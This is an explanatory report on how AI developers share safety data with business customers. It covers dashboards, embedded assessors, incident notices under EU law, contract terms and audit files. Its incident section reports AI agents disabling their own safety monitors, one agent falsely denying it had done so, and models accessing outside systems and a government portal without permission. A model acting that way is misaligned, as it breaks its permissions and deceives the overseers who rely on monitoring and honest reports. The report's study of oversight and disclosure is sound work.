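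If a supplier sends information to a regulator, the screening firm may never see it. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires suppliers to help the firm itself, and Schnurr acknowledges that the article provides no separate legal basis for sending information to an authority instead. Official guidance would have to explain when doing so satisfies the supplier's duty. Sending the information to a trusted third party fits the law more easily, because the contract can require the third party to report back to the firm. For example, the third party could confirm that a classifier misses fewer than 10% of hidden instructions without revealing which ones it misses.

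The parties also have to decide who starts the exchange. Schnurr advises developers to announce model updates without being asked, and the same approach makes sense for changed classifiers, newly discovered weaknesses and corrections to earlier figures. Customers should ask when they need something specific to their own work, such as an explanation of why a filter blocked 900 of the firm's applications in March.

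A dashboard falls between the two, because the developer posts the information without being asked but the customer has to look at it. A safety team with one part-time member might not open it for three weeks. The developer should therefore message customers whenever a change could affect their results, and use the dashboard for figures that people check routinely. This would also mean fewer broad requests, which Schnurr warns can delay answers to legitimate ones.

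The table shows one reasonable way to divide the data. "Own customer" means the customer whose traffic produced it.

| Type of data | Channel | Level of detail | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own flags and blocks | Own customer | Each request, with category and severity | Minutes to one day |
| Flag rate compared with similar customers | Bilateral | Quarter of the group into which the customer falls | One month |
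| Service-wide flag rate | Public | Rate by broad category, without volumes | One quarter |
| Confirmed harm and false detections | Bilateral | Rate, definition of harm and margin of error | Two to four weeks, for review |
| Overall miss rate | Bilateral | Rate for a named test set and detector version | Quarterly, and after a detector change |
| Misses by type of attack | Trusted testers; protective instructions to affected customers | Full detail for testers, less for customers | None for testers; details to customers after a fix |
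| Resistance to misuse in tests | Public | Score for each snapshot, with a general description of the test | At release |
| Unauthorised agent actions | Own customer; totals to others | Full session for the customer affected | Same day; one quarter for totals |
| Time to correct problems | Bilateral | Median, number still open and age of the oldest | Quarterly |
| Share of traffic monitored | Bilateral | Share covered by each type of check, but not where the gaps are | One month |
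| Changes to models and classifiers | Bilateral, sent unasked | Date, component and measured effect | Before the change, except in an emergency |
| Exact thresholds and detection rules | Regulator or trusted third party | Full detail | During an inspection |
| Text from other customers' traffic | None | None | Never |

The developer should be most reluctant to delay data about a customer's own traffic. The customer already has the underlying requests, so sharing this data reveals nothing about other customers. An attacker could still open an account to study how the detector responds, so the developer might give new accounts daily totals and established businesses results for each request.

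### A proposal for models used inside a developer

Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal for models that developers use for their own work, a more secretive area than customer dashboards. These models may help design new systems, generate training data or run safety tests, and some are never sold. They still matter to customers, because faults in an internal model could affect the next public one.

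The proposal covers the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards around them and the rules for staff. Developers would publish a general summary and give more detailed reports to regulators or independent evaluators. Some information could reach evaluators first and the public a little later. If a developer cannot disclose everything, the proposal gives priority to four subjects:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond;
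- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models;
- which safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Developers would report whenever their use of these models changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can easily check whether a company has met a fixed deadline, while a report triggered by a change may be more informative but depends on the company noticing it. They also support longer reports when the risk has grown, and reports that mostly confirm the previous one when little has changed.

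The same rule would work well for a customer's model documentation. The customer would get a notice when something changed and a short confirmation every 90 days when nothing had. Without the confirmation, the customer couldn't tell whether nothing had changed or nobody had checked. Flag rates would need to be reported much more often than every 90 days.

Charnock and colleagues recognise that readers may be unable to verify such reports, because a developer could understate a risk that no outsider can examine. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, since regulators could later use the written record against the company. Customers may want stronger evidence that a report is accurate.

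### METR's access to Anthropic

Developers can let outsiders check information they withhold from the public by using an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six people received company equipment and workspace.

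METR published an assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but had no veto over the report. The report states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings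 depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker formal protection, since its terms let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, probably because the review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it contained less for the company to remove. Customers who compare assessments should therefore look at what the assessor saw and what the developer removed, as well as the formal terms.

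Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei would allow redactions for security, legal privilege and proprietary information. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." Readers will find Amodei's rule hard to check, because the same evidence can be both proprietary and unfavourable.

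Even a parliamentary committee has had difficulty getting the full text. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying that disclosing it publicly could help other developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. That request is harder to refuse on the same grounds, because other developers would see a confidential copy only if somebody leaked it.

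### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their work covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, and each has an agreed scope. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail about two of these arrangements.

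| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the November assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
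| Access | Employee-like | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can disclose about those limits | That redactions took place and whether findings depended on them | The conditions and limitations of its work | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

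Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and covers computing costs, but it doesn't pay for the assessment itself. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, but customers won't.

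In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the promise, but welcomed the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had started at all. Transluce expects a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

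### What customers gain from an embedded assessor

The screening firm would learn almost nothing from the November report on Anthropic about how well a model scores CVs, because METR was studying the pace of AI research. Transluce's pilot is more relevant. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests often miss deceptive behaviour, the screening firm should put less weight on the related scores in OpenAI's system cards.

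Assessors can also see parts of a developer's work that customers cannot test from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release can miss problems that arise earlier, and that many risks depend on the controls around a model. For example, a risk may depend on whether the developer's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model.

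Customers could ask for an assessor to check the specific figures they are shown. If a dashboard gives a classifier's miss rate as 8%, the assessor could recalculate the rate from the underlying data, check which snapshot and detector version it describes, and publish a one-page statement of the result. The customer would then have more confidence in the figure without seeing any of the attacks. None of the announced arrangements includes this service, but it would probably require much less access than the assessments already under way.

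Critics doubt that embedded assessors are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Edwards calls seating auditors beside a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." These objections are persuasive reasons not to treat an assessor as a substitute for a regulator, which can compel answers and impose penalties. They are weaker reasons to reject an assessor's evidence, especially when the assessor reports its limits as openly as METR did.

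Sharing secrets with an assessor also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses. Keeping the data on the developer's systems, as OpenAI does with its on-site environment, reduces this risk.

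An assessment also covers a limited period. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January, so it would not cover a classifier that OpenAI replaced in March. An assessor also would not notice a sudden doubling in the firm's refusals, or know that recruiters were rejecting too many nurses. The firm still needs its own traffic data, prompt notice of changes and regular tests on its own CVs. If those tests show that hidden instructions are raising applicants' scores, it should add human review even if an assessor has praised the developer's safeguards.

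## Telling customers about safety incidents

A dashboard averages its figures over many requests, so a short fault can harm people without visibly changing the figures. Suppose a routing error on 12 May makes the model read only the first two pages of each CV, and the developer fixes it after six hours. The screening firm sends about 8,300 requests in that time, about 830 of them with longer CVs. If the model normally gets 1% of its scores wrong, the firm's error rate for May rises to about 1.08%. A reviewer who checked 2,000 random scores from that month would expect to find about 22 wrong ones instead of 20.

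Long CVs often belong to people with long careers, so the error would mostly hurt older applicants. The firm could rescore all 830 CVs in an afternoon if somebody told it which six hours to check.

A monthly figure comes too late to tell customers about a single serious case, such as a leaked medical history, so the developer has to contact them directly. Unlike a routine change notice, an incident notice covers something the developer did not intend and may not yet understand.

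### From detection to closure

The table sets out a procedure for the developer, with invented times for the CV error.

| Step | What the developer does | The CV error |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Records who noticed the problem and when, and saves the logs | 12 May, 14:30: an engineer notices unusually short inputs and reverses the routing change at 15:00 |
| Judge severity | Estimates the possible harm, the number of people affected and whether the problem continues | 17:00: high, because applicants may lose interviews |
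| Identify versions and customers | Searches the logs by snapshot, host, region and time | 13 May, 09:00: one snapshot, 140 customers |
| Send a first notice | Tells those customers what it knows and what they can do | 13 May, 10:00 |
| Update | Reports at the promised time, even if it has learned nothing new | 14 May, 10:00 |
| Correct | Names any earlier statement that was wrong and replaces it | 16 May: the error began 50 minutes earlier than first thought, which adds about 115 of the firm's CVs |
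| Close | Explains the cause, the fix and how it tested the fix, and gives final numbers | 2 June |

The first step is to preserve the logs. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and companies may lose or overwrite it before they know anything has happened. A developer that keeps its logs for only 30 days may be unable to tell which customers a fault affected if no one notices it until the sixth week.

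Severity depends partly on how each customer uses the model. The CV error would not have affected a company that sends the model short chat messages. The developer often doesn't know how customers use its model, so it should judge severity by the most serious use it can reasonably expect. A workable rule would be to send the first notice within 24 hours whenever customers could still prevent or undo harm, even if the developer hasn't found the cause.

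A cloud host has to forward the notice to its own customers, and the firm and the employers must decide whether to tell applicants.

### Legal deadlines and who receives the reports

The EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the reports go to authorities. Once the high-risk rules cover recruitment in December 2027, Article 73 will require the screening firm to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. This national body enforces the Act for such products. The firm must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first.

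The Code of Practice sets similar deadlines for developers that have signed it. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains. Signatories report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| Type of incident | Article 73: latest report by the provider of a high-risk system | Code: latest initial report by the model's developer, save in exceptional circumstances |
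|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states) | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

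The reporting period under the Code starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, while the period under Article 73 starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident itself. If the CV error led employers to reject older applicants unlawfully, the firm would probably have 15 days to report it, or 2 days if the same thing happened across several countries.

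A developer's first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the response. The developer can report the root cause later. It updates the authorities at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution, and keeps its records for at least five years. The Code's preamble adds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should somewhat ease developers' legal concerns about reporting quickly.

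Neither set of rules requires anyone to send customers a copy. Employers will have to tell the screening firm immediately about any serious incident they identify, and the Code asks developers to make it easy for downstream providers to report incidents to them. The Code does not ask developers to tell downstream providers what they have found themselves, though its preamble says that cooperating with those providers may involve agreements to share information.

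So the developer could learn of the CV error on 12 May, report it to the AI Office on 27 May and meet its deadline without telling the firm. Employers might have filled the jobs by then. The firm could hardly report the incident itself, because it would not know about it.

Data protection law is the main exception. If an incident exposes personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes the data for another company to notify that company without undue delay. The CV error exposed no data, so the firm could not rely on this rule.

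### Four disclosures in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which their models acted outside their instructions or permissions. Most of the available evidence concerns what the companies told governments and the public.

| Case | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Direct notice to business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model enters Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The agency responsible, by email on 10 September; the public later that month | None reported |
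| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | 3 and 6 October | The public, 20 October | None reported |
| Anthropic models enter outside systems during cybersecurity tests | Before the disclosures | The public, between 30 July and 9 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses a long-running internal model | Before July; exact dates not published | The public, 20 July | None mentioned |

The Medicare case has the fullest record because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An experimental OpenAI model, which the company was training and testing internally, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of older training and test runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September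 at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the email. About 55 passed before OpenAI had documented the incident and 29 afterwards. With a five-day limit like the one in the Code, the agency would have heard by 17 August. A better email address would have saved only a day or two, although the message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

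The first email was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reported that OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Anyone at the agency who had relied on the email would have had less reason to replace those credentials. A correction should therefore quote the sentence it replaces, so that people who acted on that sentence know they have more to do.

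The scope also grew. The email concerned one agency, the September statement covered four, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a later notice about a sixth government site.

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed times. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but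 this created no reporting duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

OpenAI's business customers had no urgent need for a notice about the experimental model, because no customer was using it. They had more reason to want one in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts on 3 October while working on OpenAI's internal code. Three days later, another agent working on internal code, this one running on GPT-6 Astra, removed its own monitor and then told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI also reported several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, and had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It did not count the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan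 Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

OpenAI published its account within 17 days of the first incident, far sooner than in the Medicare case. But it did so in a blog post (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Customers also use GPT-6 Astra, and those that let it edit their code would want to know which snapshot was involved and whether to check their own monitors. A dashboard would be especially misleading here, because an agent that switches off a monitor also reduces the number of alerts.

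Anthropic's four incidents happened during tests of its models' cybersecurity skills. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems belonging to outside organisations. The table gives the dates of public disclosure. Public reporting does not make clear when Anthropic contacted each organisation or whether it sent customers a separate notice.

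Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. This was useful to Australia, and customers would also benefit from being told when an incident did not affect them, since each may otherwise spend days checking.

The July case was the least urgent for customers, because only OpenAI's own staff were using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not predicted from its existing tests, such as publishing a result on a public website when told to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole session and can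 stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

OpenAI published this account several weeks after restoring limited access. It is a fairly good example of a closing report because it explains what failed, what changed and how OpenAI tested the change. If customers had been running the model, it would have been too late as a first notice.

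### How early to send the first notice

An early notice may be a false alarm. Suppose the developer thinks there is only a 20% chance that the CV error is real. The firm would need about 28 hours to read the 830 long CVs at two minutes each. On average this would correct 166 scores, or one for every ten minutes of work, which seems worth it. But if the developer sent a similar warning every week, the firm would spend more than 1,400 hours a year checking CVs and would probably start to ignore the warnings. The developer can reduce this problem by estimating how likely each fault is to be real, withdrawing false alarms promptly and reporting each year how many of its warnings were correct.

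Developers may also want to finish their investigation before disclosing an incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said it had meant to send the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay gave anyone with worse intentions more time to find the vulnerability, which was still there on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach.

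Waiting makes more sense when a suspect under investigation would see the notice. If a developer believes that one customer is attacking others through its service, it can tell the victims what happened without saying whom it suspects. If the police ask it to say nothing, it should set a date with them to review the delay.

If a weakness is still open and a notice could help attackers, the developer can tell customers how to protect themselves and share the details after the fix. The owner of the vulnerable system needs the technical details sooner, to make the repair. Services Australia needed them to repair its portal, but OpenAI's other contacts did not.

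On balance, a developer should send a first notice as soon as customers can act on it, even if the notice is short and partly uncertain. The Medicare case is only one example, but it suggests that an account may still be inaccurate after a month of work.

### A first notice for the screening firm

The developer could send the firm something like this about the CV error. The snapshot name is invented.

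> **Incident notice 1, sent 13 May at 10:00 UTC to your safety contact and deputy by email and telephone** We ask you to confirm that you have received this. On 12 May, from 09:00 to 15:00 UTC, snapshot example-model-2027-03-02 on our own API in Europe read only about the first two pages of longer documents and gave no error message. We stopped the error at 15:00, but it may have started up to an hour before 09:00. Your account sent 8,312 requests in this period, and 827 of them contained documents long enough to be affected. We attach their request numbers. We don't know how many scores changed. We have found no problem with other snapshots, but we have not yet checked the same model on cloud hosts. We have found no sign that your documents reached other customers in Europe, but we have not finished checking other regions. We ask you to hold any rejections based on these 827 scores, and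 to score the applications again or have a person read them. You can keep using the model for new applications. We will send the next update on 14 May at 10:00 UTC, even if we have nothing new to report. Until then, you can reach the engineer in charge at the number below.

The firm can act on this without knowing the cause. It would ask employers to pause the affected rejections. It would then rerun the 827 applications and send each employer a list of applicants whose scores changed. Suppose 60 of them now scored high enough for an interview, and 45 of those were over fifty. The employers could still interview all 60 if the jobs were open. The firm would also have evidence of a possible breach of age-discrimination law, which from December 2027 could trigger a separate reporting deadline under Article 73. It should therefore record when the notice arrived and when it first saw the new scores.

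## Writing the contract and preparing the life-cycle audit

The screening firm can count on a notice like this, and on most dashboard figures, only if the developer has promised to provide them. The contract also affects what an auditor can find two years later, because a developer has little reason to keep records it never agreed to keep.

### Official templates

The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for the written agreements that Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require from December 2027. Under the European Commission's amended text, the Office must publish any such terms free of charge. It does not appear to have published any as of early December 2026.

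Related guidance has also been slow to arrive. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission statement, also lists a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after release. In June 2026 Schnurr was still calling for guidance from the AI Office and noted that downstream companies were already asking their suppliers for clarity.

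Two other sets of terms are easy to mistake for the missing ones. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, published on 29 October 2026, belongs to the Data Act, a separate law mainly about connected products and cloud services. But it includes a contract for voluntary sharing of any kind of data, which the firm could adapt.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are closer to what the firm needs. They are a working document for public bodies that buy AI systems and do not represent the Commission's official position. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that a second template covers non-high-risk systems. The high-risk version requires the supplier to update its documentation with every substantial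 modification, keep the logs it controls for the length of the contract, and hand them over at the end. If the system stops meeting the agreed requirements, the supplier must correct it immediately and tell the buyer.

Buyers can choose to include a clause that gives them real-time access to the purchased system's logs. This is the closest any of these templates comes to requiring a live dashboard, but the clause doesn't cover the model developer's internal monitoring.

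If a city council bought the screening tool on these terms, the firm would be the supplier and would have to promise the council immediate corrections, even if the developer had made no such promise to the firm. The firm should therefore get matching terms from the developer before it signs with the council.

The clauses also leave the hardest part to the parties, because the accuracy clause refers to an annex where they must fill in the metrics and required levels themselves. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells uses this clause to argue that "nothing has really changed" in the content since the previous version.

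### Terms to ask for

Developers rarely publish negotiated contracts, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on their standard terms and what they already offer everyone.

| Subject | What the firm should ask for | What a small customer can probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Numerator, denominator, unit and time zone of each measure, in an annex | The developer's own definitions, if it has written them down |
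| Versions covered | Snapshot and detector version beside every figure | The model name in each response |
| Update frequency | Daily counts and monthly reviewed figures | Whatever the console shows |
| Notice | 30 days for planned changes; 24 hours for incidents that customers can act on | A public change log and retirement dates |
| Requests for more data | A named contact and an answer within 14 days | The same limit, if the firm is in the EU and the developer has signed the Code of Practice |
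| Retention | The records behind each figure for two years | Only what the firm saves itself |
| Confidentiality | Permission to show figures to auditors, employers and regulators | Permission to disclose what the law compels |
| Permission to test | Written approval of agreed attacks from the firm's own account | An email approving one described test |
| Audit | A yearly check of chosen figures by an outside assessor | A report shared with other customers |
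| Regulator access | The developer answers the authority directly, by the authority's deadline | The same, where the law requires it |
| Late or wrong data | Correction within five days, and a right to leave without penalty | A small credit, or the ordinary right to cancel |

Definitions cost the developer least and prevent the most arguments. A clause for one measure might read:

> "Flag rate" means, for each UTC day, the number of the customer's requests that the detector marked as possibly harmful, divided by the number it checked. The developer will report both numbers, the snapshot and the detector version. The developer will give 30 days' notice before changing this definition, and will report the old and new rates side by side for 60 days.

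Requiring both numbers matters more than it may seem, because a customer who receives only a percentage can't check it.

The firm needs permission to test because planted CVs may breach a developer's standard terms. In a June 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI bars customers from bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations. Submitting a CV with hidden instructions is arguably an attempt to do that. Abraham and Bucknall found an explicit ban on benchmarking only at Cohere, but an undated copy of xAI's customer terms also forbids using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. The permission should specify the account, dates and kinds of test, so that the developer's abuse team can recognise the tests.

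Retention is harder because the records contain applicants' personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, but this does not mean they must keep every customer's requests. A sensible compromise would be to keep the request numbers, flags and version fields for two years, but keep the text only for flagged applications and a random sample of the others. The firm's lawyers would still have to decide how long data protection law allows it to store the text.

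Confidentiality clauses can also hinder an audit. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page offers customers OpenAI's security report under terms that allow disclosure when the law compels it, provided OpenAI is notified first. A firm that wants to show safety figures to a regulator voluntarily should ask for a clause that expressly allows it.

A fee credit is a weak remedy for bad data. If the firm pays $10,000 a month and gets a 10% credit whenever a figure is late or wrong, the $1,000 would pay a reviewer at $30 an hour for about 33 hours, long enough to read 1,000 flagged applications once. It would cover little of the cost of a discrimination claim. The firm would gain more from a right to stay on the old snapshot while the developer corrects the figure, or to leave without paying the rest of a minimum commitment. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a set of sample terms, separates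 events that justify suspension from those that justify termination. The firm's contract could do the same, letting it suspend payments if a figure is ten days late and terminate if the developer knowingly supplies a false one.

Schnurr recommends that agreements plan for a supplier that cannot or will not provide the information, and warns that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when the customer needs it most. Lawyers on both sides will be much more cautious by then, so the contract should list the records the developer will hand over, such as affected request numbers and version fields.

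### What a small customer can get instead

A standard audit right can be narrow, as OpenAI's data protection terms show. In the copy in Law Insider's *Common use of Processing Requirements Clause in Contracts*, a customer can request compliance information once a year. OpenAI cooperates with audits where the law requires it, with the customer paying the full cost, and may provide a summary of an outside audit instead where the law permits. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, notes that data protection authorities may disagree about whether making the customer pay complies with European law. These terms cover personal data and would not let the firm audit a flag rate.

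Commissioning its own audit would rarely make sense for a small firm. If the audit cost $50,000, a firm that spends $10,000 a month on the model would pay five months' fees to check a few numbers. If 500 customers split the cost of a more thorough $200,000 audit, each would pay $400.

Companies already share security audits in this way, as the Salesforce page shows. These audits reveal little about the model itself, so *Auditors Role in Managing Hidden Vendor Risk*, by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, suggests asking whether the contract also provides information about model changes, testing, incidents and control failures.

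A shared report on safety data would have to be more specific. For each figure, it should give the definition, the period, the snapshot and detector version, the result of the assessor's own calculation, and anything the developer withheld. The firm should also ask for a short letter covering the months since the reporting period ended.

Such a report could show that the developer counts flags correctly and that its detector catches the share of attacks the developer claims, but the firm would still need its own tests.

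Small customers should gain some bargaining power in December 2027. Schnurr interprets Article 25(4) as mandatory for suppliers within its scope, so the parties can decide how to cooperate but cannot waive the duty. On that reading, a standard contract that offered a high-risk provider no help would not satisfy the duty. Until December 2027, the firm should probably use its limited influence to negotiate definitions, notice of changes and permission to test, which the developer can grant with little effort.

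### The audit file

An audit file connects each claim about the system to evidence that somebody else can check. The firm should start the file before release, because it can't recreate some of the evidence later.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | How an auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The tool scores applicants only against the job description | Dated statement of purpose, system prompt, developer's use policy and known limitations | Firm; developer for the last two | Compares the statement with the prompt and with what the firm tells employers |
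| Testing | Fewer than 1% of hidden instructions raise a score | Test CVs, raw answers, snapshot name and the limits set beforehand | Firm; developer for its own tests | Reruns 50 of the 500 CVs and confirms that the limits are older than the results |
| Release | Employers received the version that the firm tested | Release record and model names from live responses | Firm; developer for the link to its system card | Matches the first week's responses with the test report |
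| Operation | The flag rate stayed near 0.11% | Daily counts, flagged request numbers and review notes | Developer or host; firm for its reviews | Recalculates one month from the logs |
| Change | The firm retested after every important change | Notices, new test results and the decisions that followed | Both | Picks five notices and looks for the retests, then looks for jumps in the data without a notice |
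| Retirement | The firm can still explain old scores | Saved requests, answers, version fields and documentation | Firm; developer for archived documents | Picks ten old rejections and tries to reconstruct each one |

The second check at the change stage is more revealing because an unexplained jump in refusals may point to a change the developer didn't announce, which an auditor who starts from the notices will miss.

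The file should also list missing evidence. Much of the evidence belongs to other companies, so a file with no gaps would be suspicious. If the firm asked for the detector version on 3 May and the developer refused on 12 May, the file should include both letters and a record of what the firm did instead.

Each item needs a named person who can answer questions about it. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers of the most advanced models should assign four responsibilities for systemic risk under the Code: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These rules don't cover ordinary hiring errors, but the division is useful for a dashboard too, because the person who produces the flag rate should not be the only one who vouches for it.

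Auditors have few official standards to apply so far. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the planned European standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, was ready. For now, the auditor of a screening tool has to judge most of the file against the contract and the text of the Act.

The audit should also cover the firm's own procedures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* advise auditors to confirm that contracts contain the audit requirements for vendors, that a policy maps the cloud provider's responsibilities, and that the company reviews its policies at least once a year.

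### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

Screenshots are poor evidence for the operation row, though many safety teams will be tempted to use them. A screenshot of a dashboard that displays "0.11%" rarely includes the definition, detector version and selected filters that an auditor needs. The auditor can't recalculate the figure from it, and anyone with a browser can change the number on a page before capturing it. The developer may also revise the figure later. If late reviews raise March's rate to 0.14%, the screenshot will no longer match the dashboard, and neither will show why.

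A better record is a data file that the firm downloads automatically each month, containing the request numbers, the fraction's numerator and denominator, and the version fields. The firm can calculate a hash of the file and email it to its auditor the same day. If the hash still matches two years later, the firm has not altered the file since, though the numbers may have been wrong from the start.

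The one good use for a screenshot is to help show what the firm's safety team was looking at on the morning of a decision, such as a decision on 2 April to continue without human review.

### Auditing one figure

Suppose the developer's dashboard shows the firm a flag rate of 0.109% for March, and the firm hires an auditor in early April to check it. The auditor can do part of the work from the firm's records. The rest requires internal access at the developer, so the developer's staff or an outside assessor with that access has to do it.

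| Step | With the firm's records | Only the developer or an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the definition | Write it down and ask the developer to confirm it | Check that the dashboard's code follows it |
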